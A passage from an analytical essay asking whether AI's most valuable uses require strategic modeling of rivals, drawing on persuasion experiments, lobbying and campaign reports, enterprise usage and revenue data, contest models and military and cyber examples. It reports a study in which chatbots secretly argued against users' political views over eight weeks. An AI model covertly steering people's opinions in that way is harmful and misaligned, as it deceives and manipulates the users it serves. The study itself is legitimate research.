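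These results suggest that a chatbot persuades mainly by making many claims, some of which suit the listener, rather than by predicting which claim will suit her. That takes much less strategic modeling than a good negotiator uses. But in the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Part of that difference may come from responding to what the listener said, although a conversation also leaves room for more claims.

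Getting people to act may work differently from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in total. In the second, talking to a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. Of the eight approaches, the information-based one was the least effective, at 16.2 points. The most effective, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among techniques during the conversation, but the best single technique achieved 21.2, so the benefit of choosing was modest. Signing increased mainly among people who already supported the cause, while opinions changed mainly among those who didn't. A campaign trying to raise turnout therefore needs to know who its supporters are, but it can learn that from a good list without any strategic modeling.

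In a smaller study, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to separate persuasion from strategic modeling directly. In their game, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about them. Revealing two particular facts will persuade the listener, but revealing every fact leads the listener to choose a different proposal. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and wants, and then withhold some facts.

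The first listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts. When its knowledge and preferences were hidden, people persuaded it 29 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 model 6 percent, no better than chance. It also revealed about twice as many facts as people did and asked fewer questions. When the persuader could see the program's knowledge and preferences, o3 succeeded 65 percent of the time and people 22 percent. Although o3 was poor at finding out what the program knew and wanted, it did better than human persuaders when the listeners were people, though the difference was statistically significant only when o3 could see this information about them.

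This shows that persuasion doesn't require much strategic modeling, but not that current models are bad at it, since o3 dates from April 2025. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on a different task, in which they had to make characters believe certain things by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of cases and was the only model to outperform the human participants. But the characters did only what the model directed, so the task didn't test whether a model could anticipate people with their own plans.

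All these persuasion experiments also lack an opponent. The listener hears from one persuader and then gives her opinion, whereas a voter hears from both campaigns. If each side has a chatbot that can produce 37 claims in a conversation, neither gains an advantage from quantity. The better strategy may then be to choose claims that the other side can't easily answer, or to warn voters about an attack before it comes, neither of which the persuaders in these studies had to do.

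### Getting people to listen

A chatbot can persuade people about politics only if they are in a conversation about it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. Some of the chatbots secretly argued against the voter's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

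After eight weeks, the opinions of people targeted by the secret campaign had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a ballot on the policy, the secret campaign would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point and the open conversation by an estimated 21. Four in ten people in the secret campaign never encountered the argument, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings for it. Among those who did encounter it, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

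Secret persuasion also requires more strategic modeling than open persuasion, because the chatbot has to judge when a remark would arouse suspicion. It didn't fully avoid suspicion here, as users of the secretly persuasive version were somewhat more likely to say it was biased and trying to persuade them, and were less willing to keep using it. A company planning such a campaign would have to weigh the risk of losing customers and being caught by outside auditors against a very small persuasive effect.

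Because attention is scarce, a campaign may gain more by choosing whom to approach than by perfecting its message. That choice raises the problem of the three districts again, because the other campaign is competing for many of the same people.

### What lobbyists and campaigns use AI for

The documented uses of AI in lobbying are mostly research and drafting. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, the head of one firm says junior staff use AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings. Another lobbyist expects it to help small firms like his analyze legislation faster and compete with larger ones, but he and others would resist using it to write proposed bills. A lobbyist interviewed by Law360 suggested using it to read long bills and work out what they would mean for clients.

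*AI in lobbying* (Cnockaert, 2026) reports that Canadian lobbyists similarly think AI saves time but can't replace good strategy or personal relationships. They may be right, but they sell both, so their opinion is weak evidence about what AI could do.

Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription, despite the limits AI companies place on political use. The number of users is probably higher, because staff and consultants can have their own accounts. The count also doesn't show whether campaigns used the subscriptions to fix the grammar of a press release or to decide where to advertise.

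CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters than before, and sometimes to persuade them. The AI writes its own replies to voters, although people may still decide whom it contacts and for what purpose.

Some candidates also try to influence the chatbots that voters consult, as The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* reports. This gives them another way to sway voters, though it may not reach many yet. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote came up in about 0.01 percent. If both parties write for the same chatbots, each will have to consider what the other is publishing, and the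 companies that run the chatbots may respond to both.

None of these reports describes an AI deciding a campaign's strategy, such as which districts to abandon or what to offer an undecided legislator. It may be happening anyway, since campaigns would have good reason to keep it secret. Users can also move easily from research to strategy. The battery recycler's lobbyist might first ask an AI which clauses of the energy bill affect her client, which doesn't depend on how anyone will respond, and then ask which of the four undecided members to approach first. A good answer to the second question has to consider how the mining companies will respond.

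## Whether the most valuable uses of AI are the competitive ones

The fourth premise of the argument is that much of AI's value lies in tasks without a rival. The battery recycler's lobbyist can get both research and strategy from one AI subscription, and her invoice doesn't list them separately. Any estimate of how much of AI's value is competitive therefore depends on what one counts as competitive.

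### Four ways to count

Value can mean the gain to whoever uses the AI or the gain to society, which is the user's gain minus what competitors lose plus what other people get for free. A use can be competitive because of the task the AI performs or because of the purpose the task serves. Writing code to help a firm compete with its rivals is a technical task with a competitive purpose.

Suppose a battery company uses AI for three jobs in a year, with these invented results:

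| Job | Competitive task? | Competitive purpose? | Gain to the company | Gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a cheaper electrolyte | No | No | $4m | $20m |
| Rewriting its online store to win a rival's customers | No | Yes | $6m | $4m |
| Planning its bids against that rival for a supply contract | Yes | Yes | $5m | $1m |

Competitive uses make up 33 percent of the value to the company by task and 73 percent by purpose. Their share of the value to society is smaller, at 4 percent by task and 20 percent by purpose.

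The count by purpose is also unstable. The company presumably wants the cheaper electrolyte to outsell its rival. If that makes the first job competitive too, then nearly everything a firm does in a market with competitors is competitive.

For the argument about strategic awareness, value should be counted by task, because the argument concerns what an AI must understand to do its work. Society's gain is the right measure of what people would give up without strategically aware systems. But developers build what customers will pay for, so the user's gain is a better guide to which systems will exist. The premise is also about "much" of the value rather than "most", so it could be true even if the single most valuable use were competitive.

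### Sorting the main uses

Every major use of AI includes some tasks that demand little strategic modeling and some that demand more:

| Use | Lower demand | Higher demand |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixing a bug, updating old code | Designing a system that people will try to cheat |
| Research | Analyzing data, designing a molecule | Deciding when to publish or file a patent |
| Customer service | Explaining how to reset a password | Handling refund claims that may be false |
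| Marketing and sales | Writing a product description | Negotiating, setting prices against a rival |
| Finance | Bookkeeping, tax forms | Selling a large holding, takeover bids |
| Law | Checking a lease for missing clauses | Litigation, settlement talks |
| Cybersecurity | Finding flaws in one's own code | Tracking an intruder who is trying to hide |
| Military | Scheduling repairs | Targeting, deception, planning an attack |

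Software and research mostly need little strategic modeling and military operations mostly need a lot, but several other uses are hard to classify. Marketing looks competitive, but chatbots in the persuasion experiments gained little from adapting to their listeners. Most customer service is close to a common-interest task because the company and the customer both want the problem solved.

In finance, the need to model other traders depends on the size of the trade. Someone investing $5,000 can take share prices as given, because her order won't move them. A fund selling $2 billion of a thinly traded stock has to hide what it is doing, or other traders will sell first.

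Some of the fiercest competition in finance is over engineering. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim describe a $300 million fiber-optic cable that shortened the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders wanted it because prices in the two cities briefly diverge, and the first to notice can profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity went from lasting 97 milliseconds to lasting 7, while the profit from each one stayed about the same. Deciding that the cable was worth building required an understanding of the rivalry, but the engineers who planned its route mainly needed to know about terrain and the speed of light.

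### What people use AI for

Official business statistics show that firms using AI use it most often in competitive functions. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, when 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Among those firms, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, 45 percent in strategy and business development, and 41 percent in IT. They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. The NC Department of Commerce, in *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, also lists research and development among the functions where use is concentrated, so the leading group isn't purely commercial.

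These figures count firms, so a florist who asks for a Valentine's Day slogan counts as much as a bank whose sales staff use AI all day. They also describe departments rather than tasks, so a sales department that uses AI to edit its brochures is counted under a competitive function even though the task demands little strategic modeling. The most common uses of generative AI by workers were writing or editing (85 percent), searching for information or technical help (50 percent) and analyzing documents (47 percent). The response rate was only about 10 percent, though some 117,000 businesses responded.

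Even when companies use AI for strategy, the work may be mostly reading. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that the airline Virgin Atlantic uses AI to update old code in 30 minutes instead of two weeks, and to do weeks of competitive research in hours. The research helped shape its five-year digital strategy. Working out how other airlines would respond to a new route needs strategic modeling, but summarizing what they offer does not.

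Technical work is common in the AI companies' own data. OpenAI found that more than half of active ChatGPT Enterprise users did documentation or technical writing at least once in a week, and nearly half did technical digital work, according to TechInformed. These percentages are shares of users, so they can't be compared directly with the Census figures.

OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026) reports that between February and the summer, the number of weekly business users of Codex, the company's coding agent, grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering. Growth was fastest in the departments whose work seems more competitive, but engineering could still have added the most users if it started with many more. If 100,000 engineers and 1,000 lawyers had been using Codex in February, for example, engineering would have added 400,000 users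 and legal 107,000. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) also reports that nontechnical staff regularly use Codex for coding and other technical work, so some of the new users in legal departments may be doing noncompetitive tasks, such as writing scripts to sort contracts.

The share of Claude use that is programming depends on how it is measured. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* (2026) puts coding, the largest use, at 35 percent in February. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies conversations by what they produce and finds that code and technical work account for about a sixth. The June figure excludes Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and therefore much of the programming. Anthropic had noted in March that coding was moving from ordinary chats to automated use by other software.

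Many uses are neither technical nor competitive. Personal conversations made up about 35 percent of chats with Claude and its office agent, Cowork, on weekdays and just under half on weekends. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* puts the figure for ChatGPT at more than 70 percent of queries. People ask for recipes, workout schedules and sleep advice, none of which involves a rival. Much of this help is free or nearly free, so it adds little to revenue, but it should count as part of AI's benefit to society.

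How often people use AI for a task doesn't measure how valuable that use is, since a rare use might be worth more than a common one. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports on 207,049 sessions of research use. Data analysis took up 33.7 percent of Claude sessions and 48.1 percent of Claude Code sessions, but the scientists surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

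Strategic uses of AI could be valuable even if they are uncommon. Managers made up 23 percent of the people in Anthropic's June survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude mostly for things other than managing, and many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks. But a single conversation about whether to buy a competitor could be worth more to a company than a year of help with editing emails.

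### What they pay for

Spending is better evidence of value than the number of conversations, because customers who keep paying presumably find the product worth its price. By that measure, coding is far ahead of any other use the companies report. Anthropic (2026) said in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double the figure at the start of the year. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that in January the coding tool Cursor was earning $2 billion a year and Codex $1 billion. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) attributes Anthropic's growth this year largely to business demand for coding.

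The gap also appears among individual users. Users of Anthropic's Enterprise plan who didn't use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter of 2026, according to the October prospectus for the company's stock market listing. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026) reports from the same document that the top 5 percent of Enterprise users who did use Claude Code spent about 20 times as much. That compares the heaviest coders with average office workers, so the gap between typical users must be smaller.

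About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from usage-based charges, whose rates don't depend on what the AI is used for. A bank pays the same rate for a page of code that speeds up mortgage applications as for one that helps its traders beat another bank's. In one use described in the prospectus, which certainly involved no rival, NASA engineers used Claude Code to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*).

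Spending is also an imperfect measure of value, as the title of Rijo's article illustrates. If a newer model does the same jobs for 40 percent less, customers who give it only those jobs will spend 40 percent less and get the same benefit. Spending can overstate the value of tasks that use a lot of computing. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much per hour as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as much text.

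It may not be possible to divide the value of AI among tasks. The people interviewed at 58 companies for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that as agents spread through the company, it produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. A better product is easier to sell, so some of the extra sales may be due to the additional code.

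### Contests for a fixed prize

A user can gain a great deal from AI while society gains nothing, and economists have a simple model of how this happens. Suppose two companies compete for a contract worth $100 million, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one spends *x* million dollars and the other *y*, the first expects to gain

100 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

This is the contest model of the economist Gordon Tullock. At equilibrium each company spends $25 million, has an even chance of winning, and expects to come out $25 million ahead. Now suppose an AI system doubles the effect of every dollar spent on the bid:

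| Who has the AI | First company expects | Second company expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $25.0m | $25.0m |
| First only | $44.4m | $11.1m |
| Both | $25.0m | $25.0m |

The first company would pay up to $19.4 million to get ahead, and the second would then pay up to $13.9 million to catch up. At a price of $10 million, each does better by buying the AI, whether or not the other buys it. Both therefore buy it, their chances of winning the contract stay even, and each ends up with $15 million on average instead of $25 million. The AI's supplier takes in $20 million, but the contract is worth no more than before.

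Such a contest can demand little strategic modeling despite its high stakes. A company that treats its rival's $25 million in spending as fixed will also choose to spend $25 million, which is the equilibrium amount. So a company's willingness to pay for an advantage over a rival doesn't show that the AI providing it has to understand the rival.

In *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990), William Baumol argued that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what they reward those people for doing. In ancient Rome, respectable routes to wealth included land, moneylending and political office, while commerce and industry carried little prestige. In medieval Europe, ambitious nobles got rich by taking land and castles from each other. His modern examples include suing competitors. If he is right, whether people use AI to invent things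 or to sue each other depends mostly on which pays better, and laws can change that.

Few real prizes are completely fixed, however. A rivalry over a contract may produce a better design, a lawsuit may discourage fraud, and an advertisement may tell people about something they want. The model shows how large the gap between private and social value can be, but not how often it is that large.

### Stolen business and shared knowledge

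*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, estimates the gap for corporate research, using data on American firms from 1981 to 2001. Other firms can learn from a company's research, but they can also lose customers to its improved product.

To separate the two effects, the researchers measured how much firms overlapped in their patents and, separately, in their markets. IBM and Intel, for example, worked on similar technology but sold mostly different things, so Intel could learn from IBM's research without losing many customers to IBM. The researchers also used changes in tax credits, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was.

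They estimated a private return of 21 percent and a social return of 55 percent. Suppose $100 of research makes a firm $15 more productive, takes $6 of business from its rivals, and teaches other firms things worth $40. The firm counts the first two amounts and gets $21. Society counts the first and third and gets $55, because the $6 only changed hands. (The split is invented to match the totals.)

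In an update with data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) found a social return of about 60 percent and a private return of about 15 percent. Both studies suggest that technical work is worth much more to society than to the firm that pays for it, even when the firm's motive is to beat its competitors.

These percentages probably don't apply directly to AI, because they describe the research of large companies, most of which held patents, and a lot of what AI does is routine. An AI that makes copying easier might also raise the social return on a discovery while lowering the private return, which would discourage firms from making the next one.

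### How much of the economy is persuasion?

Persuasion is a much larger part of the economy than lobbying and advertising alone. In *One Quarter of GDP Is Persuasion* (1995), McCloskey and Klamer estimated how much of the work in each American occupation was persuasion. They counted all of a lawyer's work, for example, and a fraction of the work in many other jobs. The total was about a quarter of GDP. Antioch repeated the exercise for the Australian Treasury's journal in 2013 and got 30 percent.

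Those figures would be a serious problem for the fourth premise if they measured competitive work, but they depend on guessed fractions. Counting an occupation with a tenth of all workers as 75 percent persuasion instead of 25 percent raises the total by five percentage points.

The larger difficulty is that persuasion includes more than competition. A nurse who talks a patient into finishing his antibiotics is persuading him, and so is a manager who gets two departments to agree on a schedule. McCloskey and Klamer regarded much of this talk as useful, since people who are free to refuse have to be convinced before they will cooperate. Most of it involves no opponent, though it may still require strategic modeling because the patient can react to how the nurse puts things. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a large part of the economy depends on dealing with people than that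 it depends on competing with rivals.

They are also based on what people do at work, which measures cost. If AI makes persuasion cheap for everyone, persuasion's share of spending could fall, or rivals could buy more of it.

### The case for the competitive side

One view is that competitive uses will attract the most eager buyers. A company may lose its business if it ignores a tool that doubles its rival's chances, while ignoring a tool for tidying its records loses it only a little money. The vending machine simulation showed that agents can do competitive work, and the contest model shows why a second buyer would pay to keep up with the first.

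Military targeting is the strongest example of a valuable competitive use of AI, because a government that falls behind may lose a war. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, uses AI to find possible targets in drone video, satellite images and other data. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven software could match the targeting work of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

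The enemy responds to such systems. In 2022 Ukraine built wooden decoys of its American rocket launchers, and Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at them. A program that identifies launchers by their shape will also mistake decoys for real ones. A better program has to model where an army that knows it is being watched would put a decoy.

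Cybersecurity is a close second. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Such attacks give defenders a reason to buy whatever AI the attackers have. Attacks can also do far more harm than they earn the attackers. When criminals shut down the American payment processor Change Healthcare in 2024, its owner paid a $22 million ransom and estimated the attack's total cost for the year at about $3 billion.

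Only some of this work is strategic. A flaw in a program exists whether or not anyone intends to exploit it, so searching for flaws resembles a game against nature. In a US government competition that ended in August 2025, AI systems found 86 percent of the flaws the organizers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But choosing which flaw to repair first, or noticing that an intruder has left a false trail, requires thinking about an opponent.

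People who hold this view can also accept that competitive uses make up a small part of spending. In May 2025 the Pentagon's main contract for Maven software had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion through 2029. Spread over five years, that is roughly a tenth of what Claude Code was earning annually by February 2026. But an AI that helps choose targets needs a working knowledge of how people gain and lose power, and a few such systems could matter more for risk than a large number of systems that edit brochures.

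The share of uses that are competitive matters even less if developers sell the same model to everyone. Suppose 5 percent of customers need an AI that can outwit an opponent. As with Carlsmith's flammable tables, the other 95 percent will end up with such an AI too if one general-purpose model is cheaper to build than two specialized ones.

### The case for the technical side

Those who disagree accept that firms will pay to beat each other, but argue that these efforts partly cancel out, while a technical improvement stays useful after everyone has it. Society gains nothing if both bidders in the contest get better at bidding, but if both learn to do the contracted work for $10 million less, it saves $10 million whoever wins.

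Software supports this view because people can copy it at almost no cost. *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates that writing the most widely used free software once would cost about $4 billion, but firms would have to spend about $8.8 trillion if each wrote its own version of what it uses. The $8.8 trillion figure overstates the benefit, since many firms would do without the software or share the cost. Even 1 percent of it, though, is more than 20 times the estimated cost of writing the software once.

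The gap between what a seller earns and what everyone else gains is clearest in medicine. Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. If each prevented death is valued at $100,000, far less than governments normally use, the total benefit is $1.44 trillion. Pfizer, the largest seller, took in $36.8 billion for its vaccine in 2021. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

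Business stealing occurs in medicine too. If Pfizer's vaccine had failed, other companies would have supplied some of those doses, so any one successful vaccine added less than the full value of its doses. Most of drug development also remains after AI designs a molecule, including the human trials in which most candidates fail. Still, a second vaccine adds supply and protects against the failure of the first, whereas a second bidder's AI only cancels the first bidder's advantage.

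The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the first is mainly about what users will pay for and the second about what society gains. If inventors keep only a small part of what their work is worth, as Nordhaus estimates, a company might spend more on an AI that wins contracts than on one that makes discoveries, even though the discoveries would do far more good. But the large revenues from coding tools so far suggest that technical work can also attract paying customers.

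AI research is the hardest use to classify as competitive or not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI speeds up its own research. Finding a better training method is a technical task, and the method would stay useful if every developer had it. But the company's purpose is to win a race on which it expects its survival to depend. If uses are classified by task rather than purpose, this research supports the fourth premise and could become the largest item in its favor. However, an AI that studies AI could acquire strategic awareness from its subject matter.
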